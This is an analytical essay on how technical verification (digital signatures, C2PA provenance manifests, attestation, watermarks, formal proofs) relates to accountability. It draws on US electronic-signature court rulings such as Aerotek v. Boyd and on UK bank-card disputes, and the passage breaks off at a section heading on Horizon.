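# When technical verification makes AI accountability harder

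## What technical verification proves and what accountability needs

Technical verification gives people machine-checkable evidence about a digital object, so they do not have to simply trust whoever supplied it. A company can sign its files, hide a mark in the images its AI model generates, run the model on a chip that issues signed statements about its software, or publish a mathematical proof about a program. Each of these is a verification mechanism, a technical check that yields evidence for a specific claim about a record, file, computation or system. Interest in these mechanisms has grown with AI, partly because people can no longer tell where a realistic image came from by looking at it, and partly because few outsiders can inspect AI systems.

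Accountability is broader than technical verification and concerns who has to explain a decision, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is bad. Verification often helps. For example, a customer who can prove that a bank altered a contract after signing has a stronger case than one who can only claim it. But a passed check can also make a wrong result harder to dispute, if a court or an employer reads more into the check than it supports, or if the affected person cannot afford the expert needed to dispute the result.

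### The case for verifiable claims

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published principles they promised to follow. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report by a large group from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, made an early argument that this was not enough, because the principles were not binding and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed them. Airline passengers trust an aircraft because of the norms, laws and institutions around it rather than the manufacturer's publicity, and AI had few equivalents.

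Direct inspection was not an easy solution either, because developers have real reasons for secrecy, including trade secrets, personal data and the risk that someone will misuse a model. They can also use these reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed building AI governance around verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be shown false and open to evidence. A promise to follow a published data-use protocol comes close to that standard, unlike a promise to act in society's interests. Some technical mechanisms can support a precise claim without full disclosure. For example, a customer who rents an AI service in the cloud could get assurance that the provider is not secretly running a weaker model than the one advertised. Rival developers would benefit too, since a company that cannot tell whether its competitors are cutting corners has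 a reason to do the same.

The proposal also shifts work onto the party best able to do it. The US telecommunications agency NTIA argued in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who put AI systems into the world should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed. Lawyers call this duty the burden of proof, and whoever bears it must produce evidence for a claim or lose on it. Which side bears the burden matters a great deal to a person refused a loan or a job.

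This is a good argument, and its first proponents acknowledged its limits. Brundage and colleagues wrote that verification alone would not ensure responsible development, because some important claims cannot be verified and because public bodies must still align developers' incentives with the public interest. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) have since argued in *Don't Trust the Process* that dishonest developers can exploit the assumptions behind the technical checks.

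### What each mechanism establishes

An electronic signature is any electronic mark or action that a person adopts with intent to sign, such as a typed name, a pasted image of handwriting, or a click on a button. It does not have to involve cryptography. The evidence that a particular person clicked is usually a log kept by the signing platform or the other party to the contract, so the signature is about as reliable as whoever keeps that log.

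A digital signature sounds like the same thing and is much more specific. The signer holds a secret key, which is in effect a very large number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with the data to produce a short code. Anyone can then run a check,

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, s) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\},$$

where $pk$ is the public key, $m$ the data and $s$ the code. If the scheme is sound, the check accepts only when someone used the matching secret key on exactly that data. Change one character of $m$ and it rejects. Those three inputs are everything the check uses. Whether $m$ is true is not among them, and neither is the name of the person who had the key that afternoon; a thief's signatures are as valid as the owner's. The check rests on the key holder, who must have kept the key secret and been honest about what they signed.

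A provenance manifest applies this to media. It is a digitally signed record of the stated origin and edits of a photograph, video or sound file, attached to the file itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft helped to found. A C2PA manifest contains assertions (statements such as "created" or "edited"), a claim that connects those assertions to the signer, and a signature over the whole (C2PA, 2025). One required assertion ties the manifest to the file, so later changes to the file should break the match. C2PA also keeps a list of approved certificate authorities, which check applicants and issue certificates that connect their keys to real organisations. A viewer who relies on a manifest therefore relies on the signer and on the authority that issued the certificate.

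Attestation puts the signing key inside a chip. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it is running, signs it and sends it to a remote party, who compares it with a reference value. This check depends on the chip maker having built the device properly and protected its key, and on somebody keeping the list of reference values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for agencies that assess grant applications with AI, identifies a conflict of interest if the agency under scrutiny keeps the list, and favours an independent custodian. Even with an accurate list, attestation establishes which software ran but not whether it was any good. Election specialists have a stricter aim, software independence, which means that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable error in an election result.

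A watermark, by contrast, puts the evidence in the content itself. An encoder makes slight changes to an image, a recording or a text, and a detector later looks for them. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains that some watermarks carry information about origin and others only a reference number for looking it up. A detector can miss a mark or report one that is not there (a false positive). Young and colleagues advise extra safeguards before making a detector public, since attackers can learn from its results. The advice is sensible, but if only the AI company can run the detector, a person accused of passing off AI output as their own has to accept the company's word for the result.

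The last mechanism is the formal certificate, a mathematical proof, or the output of a proof-checking program, that a model of a system meets a written specification. Within its assumptions, it offers more certainty than any of the other mechanisms. But the model may differ from the system people use, and the specification may leave out what they care about. A proof that a car's software always brakes when the sensor reports an obstacle does not cover obstacles the sensor misses. Brundage and colleagues noted that in machine learning, it is often hard even to state the desired property mathematically. The certificate's value therefore depends heavily on choices made by whoever wrote the specification, and a layperson will rarely see those choices.

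### Accountability as a relation

None of these checks obliges anyone to explain anything. That obligation is central to the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens developed for European Union institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions, and narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, parliament, audit office or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

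Scholars have disputed whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens kept it because without it an actor is only supplying information. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

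On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because a body can publish everything it has and never face a forum that examines it. A company that publishes signed logs gives any future forum better evidence, but it has not yet answered to anyone. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, whose description of accountability includes establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct and to the reasons given for it, and building the capacity to sanction. Verification mostly helps with establishing facts, and only some of them.

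Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply the definition to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances, and they argue that people who have been harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. If these people belong in the forum, verification evidence that only the developer's engineers can read serves it badly, even when the evidence is sound.

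### A signed photograph of a staged scene

Suppose a photographer puts a dead rat on the counter of a restaurant kitchen and photographs it with a camera that signs every image. A local news site runs the picture with a badge that links to its manifest. Within a week the restaurant has lost most of its customers.

Did the check pass? Yes. The file matches what the camera signed, and the camera's certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's list.

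Readers care about whether the restaurant has rats, and the signature has no bearing on that. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the field: a valid manifest can support a file's chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture occurred. Supporters of the technology agree. C2PA disclaims any judgement on whether provenance data is true, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* state that the credentials do not indicate whether an image is fake. The staged photograph is a harder case than a false manifest, because everything in its manifest may be accurate, including the camera model, the time and the absence of later edits.

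The photographer might be answerable for the harm, as might the editor who trusted the badge or the platform that spread the picture. Cooper and colleagues describe this difficulty of assigning responsibility as "many hands", a phrase their co-author Helen Nissenbaum had used in 1996. The manifest could help a little by pointing to a particular device or fixing a time before which the picture must have existed. But the owner still needs a forum that can make the photographer explain how the rat got there.

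The signature is still useful. If the infestation had been real and the owner had dismissed the picture as AI-generated, a valid manifest from a secure camera would have done much to rebut that defence. It is good evidence about whether someone fabricated or altered the file, but no evidence about whether someone arranged the scene.

An AI system's output can also pass verification and still be wrong, even when no one intends to deceive. Cryptographers have built proofs that a particular language model computed a particular answer. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), which proposes checks on AI agents that need less computation, objects that a model can correctly compute a confident falsehood and the proof will still be valid.

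### Contest cost, false confidence and expert dispute

Contest cost is the money, time, access and expertise a person needs to dispute a result effectively. It can be high even when no cryptography is involved. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites a claim-review system that reportedly let doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reject claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The patient got a vague letter and an appeal process. *Position: AI's growing due process problem* (Rane, 2025) stresses that due process in US law includes a right to know the reasons for certain major decisions and to contest them openly. Such a right is of little use to someone who lacks the means to exercise it.

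A verification mechanism can raise or lower contest cost. A free tool that shows whether a document has changed since signing lowers it. It rises for the restaurant owner, who would have to pay a forensic expert to examine the file, and the expert would find nothing wrong with it. Showing that a mechanism raised contest cost would require a record of the fees, months and refused data requests in a real dispute, preferably compared with a similar dispute that involved no such mechanism. Without that comparison, it is hard to attribute the increase to the mechanism, because litigation is expensive anyway.

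False confidence is belief in a claim that goes beyond what the completed check supports, whether or not the claim is true. A reader who concludes from the badge alone that the kitchen has rats has false confidence even if it does have rats. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the C2PA standard, warns that some advocates of the standard have overstated what it delivers, so policymakers and the public may trust it too much.

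Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. Suppose a watermark detector finds every marked image and wrongly flags only 1 in 100 of the others. Given 10,000 images, of which 100 are marked, it will flag those 100 and about 99 unmarked ones. Someone who hears "99 per cent accurate" and treats each flag as near-certain will be wrong about roughly half of the flagged images. Jia and colleagues therefore want the response to match the strength of the evidence. A detector score may justify a closer look but still be far too weak to support a public accusation.

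To show false confidence, a researcher has to either measure what people believe, for instance by comparing people who saw a mark with people who did not, or find a decision-maker's written reasons that infer too much from a passed check. A successful attack on a watermark shows how unreliable the check is, but not that anyone thought it was more reliable.

In an expert dispute, the outcome depends on technical evidence that the affected people cannot assess themselves. Sometimes designers plan for this. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools display only high-confidence results and that companies consider giving forensic investigators access to the weaker signals. This would spare the public some confusion but would put part of the evidence about a contested image out of reach of the person in it. Evidence of an expert dispute would be a judgment, transcript or inquiry record in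 which the outcome depended on technical testimony that the affected party had no independent means of testing. Relying on experts is not always a loss for that party, since a competent independent expert may be far better than one person's word against a company's.

A ruling can show how one court treated a technical check and what each side had to prove, but not how common such cases are. A laboratory test can show how often a mechanism fails under stated conditions, even if no one was misled. Experiments with people measure what participants infer from a mark, usually when they have little to lose by being wrong.

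## Court rulings on disputed electronic signatures

Many published US disputes over electronic signatures begin as lawsuits about something else. For example, an employee sues over unpaid overtime, and the employer produces an agreement to take all disputes to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court hearing. The employee's name is typed at the bottom with a time beside it, but the employee swears that they never saw the agreement. A judge has to decide who clicked to sign it before anyone can consider the overtime claim.

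### Attribution and the burden of proof

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, governs disputed electronic signatures in most of the United States. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the act, a court cannot reject a signature merely because it is electronic. Section 9 covers whose signature it is. Under the standard wording, which appears in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9*, a signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". A company can show this in any manner, including by demonstrating "the efficacy of any security procedure" that it used to determine who signed.

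A security procedure can be as simple as a password or a telephone callback. A weak one still counts as evidence, though it deserves less weight. The word "efficacy" is difficult because the drafters left open who has to explain the procedure, in how much detail, and what a judge should do when the procedure attributes a signature to someone who denies it under oath.

Anyone who wants to enforce a contract normally has to prove that it exists. California's courts often apply this rule in three steps, which the California Court of Appeal set out in *Nampeera v. CMG Mortgage* (2026). The company first files a copy of the agreement, without having to authenticate it. The person who disputes it must then produce some evidence but does not have to prove forgery, and a sworn statement that they do not recall signing electronically can be enough. If the evidence is enough, the company must prove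 that the signature is more likely than not that person's.

The low threshold at the second step is justified. In *Iyere v. Wise Auto Group* (2023), the same court had observed that people can recognise their own handwriting but cannot confirm or deny an electronic signature by looking at their printed name. Someone who has forgotten signing by hand can check the handwriting, but a typed name offers no such check, so a person's failure to remember signing electronically is itself some evidence that they did not sign.

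Texas has the same section 9, and its Supreme Court has applied it very differently.

### Aerotek v. Boyd

Aerotek, a staffing company, hires people by the hundreds of thousands through an online application. A recruit received an email with a personal link, created a user ID and password, chose security questions and went through a series of forms, one of which was an arbitration agreement. The application stored a time-stamped record of nearly every action. According to the company, nobody at Aerotek could change those records.

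Lerone Boyd, Michael Marshall, Jimmy Allen and Trojuan Cornett all got jobs this way on a construction project and lost them soon after starting. They sued for racial discrimination and retaliation. When Aerotek asked for arbitration, each man swore that he had completed the hiring process but had never seen or signed an arbitration agreement. One lawyer represented all four, and their statements were nearly identical. Aerotek's database had a time for every signature. According to Marshall's record, for example, he consented to electronic documents at 6:31 p.m., signed the arbitration agreement at 6:42 and submitted the application at 6:43.

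The company's main witness was Phaedra Marsh, a programme manager who had worked there for nearly 20 years. She had specified how the application should behave, tested it and managed its updates, but she had not written the code and was not an IT expert. She demonstrated the process in court on a laptop. When asked if there was any way to complete it without signing the arbitration agreement, she answered, "Not with this process." Nobody from the software developer testified, and the workers' only evidence was their sworn statements.

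The trial judge sided with the workers and refused to order arbitration. A divided appeal court agreed, partly because Marsh could not adequately explain the system's security and her demonstration showed only how it worked that day. The Texas Supreme Court reversed in May 2021. Chief Justice Nathan Hecht wrote for eight of the nine justices in *Aerotek, Inc. v. Lerone Boyd, Michael Marshall, Jimmy Allen, and Trojuan Cornett* that the company's evidence was conclusive, meaning that reasonable people could not disagree about it. He wrote that "mere denials do not suffice" and that once Aerotek had proved its security procedures, the workers had to show how their signatures could have got onto the agreements without their involvement.

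Hecht thought Marsh knew the application well enough to describe it, even though she was not a programmer. When the workers suggested that the software might have had a glitch, he replied that she had described only one, a server failure that briefly kept recruits from starting. He added that the workers could have requested forensic tests to show that the application did not operate as she described. They could also have demanded documents and testimony from the other side through pre-trial discovery, but they had done neither.

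This is a fair criticism of how the workers ran their case. They could at least have questioned the developer under oath, which would probably have cost much less than a forensic examination. But they had won in two courts on their denials alone, and the hearing where they could have presented technical evidence was long over when the third court asked for it. Still, a cautious lawyer might have seen the risk, because federal judges in Texas had already rejected bare denials in similar cases.

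In later Texas disputes, once a company has proved its signing procedure, a worker's bare denial counts for nothing, and offering anything more costs money. This affects truthful and lying workers alike, since both may start with only a denial. Aerotek did have to prove its procedure first, which is more than the English presumption that computers work properly has required of litigants.

Part of the ruling also comes close to false confidence. Hecht reasoned that a record requiring secret credentials can be attributed to the one person who holds them, and he described the workers' passwords and security questions as known only to them. That inference is reasonable for the three men who applied alone, but Allen had told the court that he was not "computer savvy" and that an Aerotek assistant, Sybil Harper, had gone through and signed all his paperwork while he sat with her. Harper did not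 remember him. She testified that she always got consent at each step, but also that she usually helped recruits create their user names and passwords. If she did that for Allen, his credentials may not have been secret from her, and the log could not show which of them had clicked.

### The paper deed

Justice Jeffrey Boyd, who shares a surname with one of the workers, was the only dissenter in *Aerotek*. He began his opinion with *Ward v. Weaver*, a 1931 Texas case. Mary Weaver swore that she had never signed a deed transferring her property to Francelene Ida Ward. The deed had a signature and a notary's certificate, and it was in the county records. The notary testified that he had gone to Weaver's home and watched her sign, but she swore that he had never been in her house. The jury believed her, and the higher courts let the verdict stand because her sworn denial had created a factual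 dispute for the jury to resolve.

Boyd called Aerotek's evidence "quite compelling" and observed that someone must have sworn to facts that could not be true. He did not suggest that the workers were probably telling the truth, but he objected that the supposed impossibility of skipping the agreement depended entirely on Marsh's word. She said that the process was locked, that it had not changed since the workers used it, and that Aerotek could not alter the records. If she was wrong about any of these, the workers could be right. The two opinions also differ on where the software came from. The majority wrote that Aerotek worked with a developer to build it, while Boyd wrote that the company bought it from an outside vendor, who never testified.

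He also argued from the statute. Section 9 allows a company to prove a signature through its security procedure, which makes that evidence sufficient but not conclusive when someone contradicts it. Under the section's second paragraph, the effect of a signature depends on the surrounding circumstances and other law. Hecht answered that the 1931 decision did not bind the court and that Weaver, who supposedly signed in ink, had not opted into a statutory scheme for electronic signatures.

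Boyd seems to have the better argument on the text, since nothing in section 9 reduces the value of a sworn denial. The majority's practical concern is more persuasive. Americans make enormous numbers of contracts by clicking, and those contracts would be of little use if either side could escape them by denying the click. But under Boyd's approach, a trial judge could still disbelieve the denial. The judge in this case had watched Marsh testify but never saw anyone question the workers, because the parties had agreed to treat the workers' written statements as testimony.

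### The stamp that nobody explained

Rosa Fabian said that Renovate America called her about financing solar panels, that they dealt with each other only by telephone, and that nobody gave her a document to sign. The payments appeared on her mortgage bill. When she sued, Renovate produced a contract with her printed name under the words "DocuSigned by", a date, a 15-character code and the phrase "ID Verification Complete". DocuSign is a commercial service for signing documents online.

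The phrase suggests that someone had made a check, but Renovate never told the court what anyone had checked. Its compliance director declared that Fabian had "entered into" the contract but did not describe how. The trial judge gave both sides time for discovery on this point, and Renovate filed nothing about DocuSign's process. The California Court of Appeal, in *Fabian v. Renovate America, Inc* (2019), noted that the word "DocuSign" did not appear in any of the company's motion papers. Renovate had not explained who sent Fabian the contract, how her signature got onto it or how anyone verified her identity. The court repeated an earlier remark that the burden of authenticating an electronic signature "is not great", and held that Renovate had failed to meet it.

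The evidence in *Aerotek* and *Fabian* was very different, so the rulings don't necessarily show that Texas courts trust the machine where California courts trust the person. Aerotek had a witness who knew the system, a live demonstration and a record of each step, while Renovate had only a stamp and a bare assertion. A Texas court could well have rejected Renovate's evidence too, since the company never showed that any security procedure worked.

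The courts also differed in how they treated the trial judge, who in both cases had ruled against the company. The California Court of Appeal explained that a company in that position finds it "almost impossible" to win on appeal, because appeal judges presume that the trial judge found the company's evidence unconvincing, and they cannot weigh it again. The Texas majority found Aerotek's evidence strong enough to overrule the trial judge's view of the witnesses.

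### What companies have had to explain

In two earlier California cases, the outcome depended on how well the employer's witness explained why the electronic signature was the employee's. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), a business manager declared that employees logged in with a unique ID and password and that Ruiz had therefore signed. She did not explain how she knew that the signature was his, and the employer lost. In *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), a systems consultant explained that the employer had given the username and password directly to the recruit by telephone, and that the system made him choose a new password before he could continue. The law firm Orrick (2016) reports that the records also included the date, time and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) for the signed agreements. The appeal court found this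 evidence sufficient to authenticate the signature, even though Espejo did not recall seeing the agreement and the trial judge had ruled for him.

Both employers had a password system. Perhaps only one had a secure way of handing out the passwords, or perhaps only one thought to describe it. If the second is true, Ruiz won because the employer's declaration was badly prepared. That would still be a reasonable result, because only the employer could have supplied the missing facts.

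In *Bannister v. Marinidence Opco* (2021), an explanation of the signing process could not have shown who signed. The law firm Seyfarth describes evidence that a human resources manager had completed the hiring process for other employees without their participation. According to another firm, LCW, she could also get the information needed to enter the portal from personnel files. There was no private login, so a click might have come from either the new employee or the manager. The court upheld the trial judge's ruling for Bannister.

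Commercial signing services do not necessarily prove who signed a document. In *Nampeera*, a mortgage company relied on DocuSign's certificates of completion, whose identifying codes matched those on two employees' agreements. The employees replied that the company's IT department had created their email accounts and passwords, and that IT staff and supervisors could access the accounts. The company objected that there was no evidence that anyone had done so. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument in June 2026 because it reversed the burden of proof. The certificates might show that someone with access to the email had completed the document, but the company had to show who that person was.

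Employers with better records have won. In *Parrish v. Vulcan Materials*, which a federal court in Arizona decided in September 2025, the plaintiff denied signing and said he could not find the email inviting him to sign. *Arizona District Court Underscores the Importance of Robust E-Signature Authentication*, by Perkins Coie, lists the evidence that persuaded the judge. The agreement included his Social Security number, date of birth, postcode and an IP address. An outside company ran the system, and the employer could not retrieve his password. The log showed that two more forms were created immediately after the arbitration task was finished and were completed later the same evening.

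An employer usually has its employees' birth dates and Social Security numbers, so their presence on a form does little to rule out the employer as the signer. The outside operator and the irretrievable password are much stronger evidence because they make it harder for the employer to have signed in the plaintiff's place. The ordinary forms completed that evening also suggest that the plaintiff signed, since otherwise an impostor would have had to fill those in too, or the plaintiff would have had to complete the remaining forms without noticing that someone else had started.

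Two other recent rulings complicate the contrast between strict and lenient states. *Crosby v. Compass Group* came before a federal court in Texas in July 2025. Odean Volker (2025), in the monthly digest *Arbitration in the Fifth*, reports that the employer had shown enough to attribute the signature to its employee. She then alleged that the hiring manager, "not me", had clicked through the acknowledgements. The judge declined to order arbitration for the time being and authorised discovery. In Texas, then, a denial that names someone else with access may be enough to obtain the records, though not necessarily to win. Allen also named someone else and lost, but he had reached a full hearing without seeking discovery.

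In a case Pennsylvania's Superior Court decided in June 2026, David Levin's employer relied on a human resources director's declaration describing Levin's unique login, the box he clicked and the warning beside it that clicking meant signing. Levin offered no evidence. Judge McLaughlin (2026), in *David Levin v. Prime Communications Inc. and AT&T*, accepted that such a click could be a signature and faulted the trial judge for ignoring the declaration. But that document, coming from the employer itself, could not settle the facts alone, so the Superior Court sent the case back to the trial court. Roughly the same kind of testimony was conclusive in Texas, but in Pennsylvania untested written testimony was insufficient even without a sworn denial.

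New York has its own law on electronic signatures, and an appeal court there accepted less evidence. The ruling, available on FindLaw, concerned a patient's claims against a plastic surgery practice. The practice met its initial burden by producing the signed agreement, a signature certificate and an audit log showing who had opened the document, when, and from which IP address.

### Gaps in the log

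A detailed log can also help the person who denies signing. In *Garcia v. Stoneledge Furniture* (2024), a former employee in California sued for sexual harassment, and the employer produced an arbitration agreement from her first days in the job. An information systems analyst declared that only she could have signed it, because only she had her password. As in *Espejo*, the employer could describe unique credentials and a dedicated link.

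In *Another Blow to E-Signed Arbitration Agreements in California*, Jared Slater describes how Garcia compared the arbitration agreement with forms she had signed in the same system. Those forms had an IP address under the signature and an indication that she had used her password. The agreement had neither, and its signature looked different. The trial judge ruled for her, and the appeal court agreed.

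She needed no forensic expert to spot the missing IP address. Anyone who compared the documents side by side could see it, but only because the employer's system normally recorded IP addresses. Verification clearly made it easier for the weaker party to contest the signature here, though she needed access to the other forms to make the comparison.

*A Fact-Intensive Inquiry* (National Law Review, 2025), by the employers' law firm Epstein Becker & Green, complains that *Garcia* effectively requires a company to eliminate every possible doubt, a heavier burden than the prosecution bears in a criminal trial. That seems overstated, because the appeal judges deferred to a trial judge who had specific reasons to doubt one document, and *Espejo* had already shown that a company can win without ruling out every conceivable alternative. The article objects more persuasively to the trial judge's remark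 that the analyst had not personally seen Garcia sign. If courts treated that as a requirement, no remote signature could meet it.

### When contesting a signature pays

A person who cares only about money will pay for technical evidence if

$$p \times S > C,$$

where $p$ is the amount by which the evidence raises their chance of success, $S$ is the stake and $C$ is the cost.

In a hypothetical example, a worker truthfully denies signing an arbitration agreement. Keeping the case in court is worth $8,000 to her, and a forensic test of the employer's software costs $10,000. Without the test she is certain to lose, and with it she has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The test is therefore worth 0.6 × $8,000 = $4,800 to her, less than half its cost, so she gives up even though she would probably win with it.

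Someone who loses the argument about the signature can still bring the claim in arbitration, so the stake $S$ is only the difference between the claim's value in court and its value in arbitration. For a worker owed a few weeks' overtime, that difference could be very small.

The value of a test depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the same worker sues in a state where the employer has to explain its system, and her denial alone gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning. The test would raise this to 60 per cent and be worth only $800. She would be even less likely to buy it, but she would not need it, because the employer would have to pay for an explanation instead. The best economic argument for making the employer explain first is that it can reuse most of that explanation against the next hundred employees who deny signing, while a worker pays the full price of a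 test for one case. The drawback is that some people who did sign, but have forgotten or are lying, will escape their agreements.

Workers can also share the cost of a test. Suppose one $10,000 test would serve everyone, and each worker would gain $4,800 from it, like the first. Two workers would gain $9,600, which is less than the test costs, but three would gain $14,400, and four would each pay only $2,500. The four men in *Aerotek* were in a similar position, with one lawyer and one piece of software to examine. Sharing works less well when each person's account needs its own investigation, as Allen's might have. Many arbitration agreements also ban collective claims, as Fabian's disputed contract did, so if the signature is upheld, the people affected may have to proceed separately from then on.

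Making the losing side pay costs can determine whether the test is worth buying. If the employer must refund the test whenever the worker wins, she pays for it only in the 40 per cent of cases that she loses, and her expected gain is 0.6 × $8,000 − 0.4 × $10,000 = $800. If the loser pays whichever side wins, and the employer has also spent $10,000 on an expert, a defeat costs her $20,000 and she can expect to lose $3,200 on average. A rule that protects only the weaker party therefore encourages her to contest the signature, while one that applies to both sides may deter her. Under either rule, she must pay the first $10,000 herself unless her lawyer advances it.

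Some consumer statutes let a winning consumer recover legal fees from the business, but not the reverse. *Pulliam v. HNL Automotive Inc* was a Californian case about a defective car, with no disputed signature. A jury awarded the buyer $21,957, and the trial court then granted the $169,602 she requested in lawyers' fees. Without that rule, hardly anyone could have afforded to bring the case.

### Disputes that leave no ruling

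The hypothetical worker who gives up produces no court ruling, and neither does someone who never sues because a manager has shown them a printout with their name on it. If the main effect of verification mechanisms is to discourage challenges, even a complete collection of rulings would omit most of the evidence and understate that effect.

The cases that reach appeal courts are unrepresentative. In *Aerotek*, *Ruiz*, *Espejo*, *Fabian*, *Bannister*, *Garcia*, *Nampeera* and *Levin*, a trial judge refused to order arbitration and the company appealed. Procedure partly explains this pattern. In Pennsylvania, a company can appeal at once when a judge refuses arbitration, but an employee sent to arbitration cannot. The state's highest court confirmed this rule in 2026, as Keanna Seabrooks (2026) explains in *The Enforceability of Online Arbitration Agreements Remains Unresolved in Pennsylvania*.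 Cases in which the judge ordered arbitration are therefore much harder to find. Publication decisions narrow the selection further. The *Fabian* opinion was originally not for official publication, and the court changed its status two weeks later on request. *Nampeera* remains unpublished in this sense, so Californian lawyers generally cannot cite it.

The rulings also do not establish whether the person really signed. A judge decides whether a party has proved enough, and no later evidence revealed who had clicked in any of these cases. So it is impossible to count how often the Texas approach binds people who never signed, or how often California's releases people who did. *Aerotek* is good evidence that a court placed the cost of technical proof on four workers, but not of how large that cost would have been, because the opinions do not report what either side spent.

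### Qualified signatures in the European Union

The European Union tries to settle more of this before a dispute begins. Under its 2014 eIDAS Regulation, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one in every member state. For a digital signature to qualify, a supervised provider must verify the signer's identity and issue a certificate, and the signer must use an approved device that protects the secret key. Courts may not reject a simpler electronic signature just because it is electronic or not qualified, but the regulation does not automatically treat it as equivalent to a handwritten one.

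An employer with a qualified signature can therefore point to a third party's identity check, whereas Aerotek had only its own records and staff. The signer also gains some protection, since nobody in human resources should be able to produce the signature from a personnel file. But qualified signatures require extra effort from every signer, including the great majority who will never dispute anything. Being equivalent to a handwritten signature also gives only limited assurance, because people can contest handwritten signatures, and a thief who steals the signing device and knows the PIN can still use it.

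## Bank cards, the Post Office and the presumption that computers are reliable

A chip card is also a signing device with a PIN, and customers have been disputing its transactions for about twenty years. Typically, a customer denies making a cash withdrawal that appears on their statement. The bank finds an entry in its records that reads "PIN verified" and concludes that the customer either made the withdrawal or was careless with the PIN. The bank usually decides the complaint itself first, from records that only it holds, whereas an employer who relies on an electronic signature has to persuade a judge.

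### What "PIN verified" establishes

Most of the world's chip cards use EMV, a protocol named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. In *Security Protocols and Evidence* (2014), Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson used disputed EMV payments to study how a system can be good enough for business and still produce poor evidence.

A chip card payment has three stages. The chip first proves to the shop's terminal or the cash machine that it is genuine. The customer then enters a PIN or signs. Finally, the card computes a short code from the amount, the date and a number supplied by the terminal, using a secret key shared with the bank. Only someone with that key can check the code, so cardholders cannot check the evidence that they made a payment.

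A "PIN verified" record may show only what the terminal reported, not the result of the second stage. Murdoch and Anderson describe criminals who used stolen cards without knowing the PIN, while the terminal recorded a successful PIN check. Only a few banks compared the card's data with the terminal's carefully enough to notice. Murdoch and Anderson also report that a valid code did not always mean the card had been in the terminal that submitted the code.

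In another dispute, the bank's log recorded a PIN but the receipt showed a signature. The card had sent its own record of the transaction, protected by a cryptographic code, but the bank relied on the merchant's unprotected report and refused the refund. Merchants have a reason to report PIN use falsely, because PIN payments cost them less in fees and banks are less likely to reverse them. The bank's confidence was false, and better use of the cryptography would have helped the customer.

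### Who can check the bank's records

Alain Job sued Halifax over £2,100 of cash-machine withdrawals that he denied making, and lost in 2009. According to Murdoch and Anderson, the bank would not disclose the card's keys because it had derived them from a batch key that also protected cards still in use, and because it considered its key management commercially sensitive. Without the keys, an outside expert could not have checked the codes in the log. The bank's concern for its other customers was reasonable, but the system's design caused the problem. Murdoch and Anderson want designers to plan for disputes, so that a bank can give a hostile litigant everything needed to check a transaction without endangering anyone else.

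Few customers get to court. Complaints went first to the bank's call centre and then to bodies such as the Financial Ombudsman Service, which in the researchers' view lacked the expertise to challenge a bank's logs. The researchers describe successive waves of cash-machine fraud that banks first thought impossible and tried to blame on customers, until enough respectable people had complained. Their account draws on cases that reached them because the disputes were fierce, so it does not establish how often banks wrongly refused refunds.

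Even when both sides have experts, the logs may do little to resolve the dispute. One British gang bought goods and then had the payments reversed. At the trial, the banks' and the defence's experts differed by many millions of pounds on how much the gang had taken, and the jury could not reach a verdict.

A successful card fraud can leave the same record as a genuine payment, whereas a forged handwritten signature often leaves something for an examiner to find. This is because the criminal has to pass the card payment checks for the payment to go through. Murdoch and Anderson therefore want payment systems to be failure-evident, meaning that someone who defeats the payment check does not automatically defeat the evidence too. They suggest, for example, that regulators could require cameras on 5 per cent of cash machines. In the most secure version of EMV that they examined, the card produced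 a digital signature, but it was not sent back to the bank.

They also describe a case in which a signature would have helped the institution. A British company that monitored offenders' ankle tags kept its logs only on an unreliable central system. The company could not distinguish tampering from software faults, and prosecutors had to drop the cases that defendants challenged on technical grounds. If the base station in each offender's home had signed its own entries, faults in the central system would have mattered much less.

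The law on card payments now favours the customer. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical breakdown affected it. The bank's record of the card's use is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed to the payment, acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. If none of these applies, the customer bears at most £35 of the loss, and the bank must normally refund the rest by the end of the next business day. US law also makes the bank prove that a disputed debit-card payment was authorised, and limits the customer's loss to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering it is missing.

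This is nearly the opposite of *Aerotek v. Boyd*, in which proof of a signing procedure defeated the workers' denials. But a similar UK rule had been in force for more than four years when Murdoch and Anderson published their criticisms. Putting the burden of proof on the bank does little for the customer if the ombudsman accepts the bank's log as sufficient.

### Horizon

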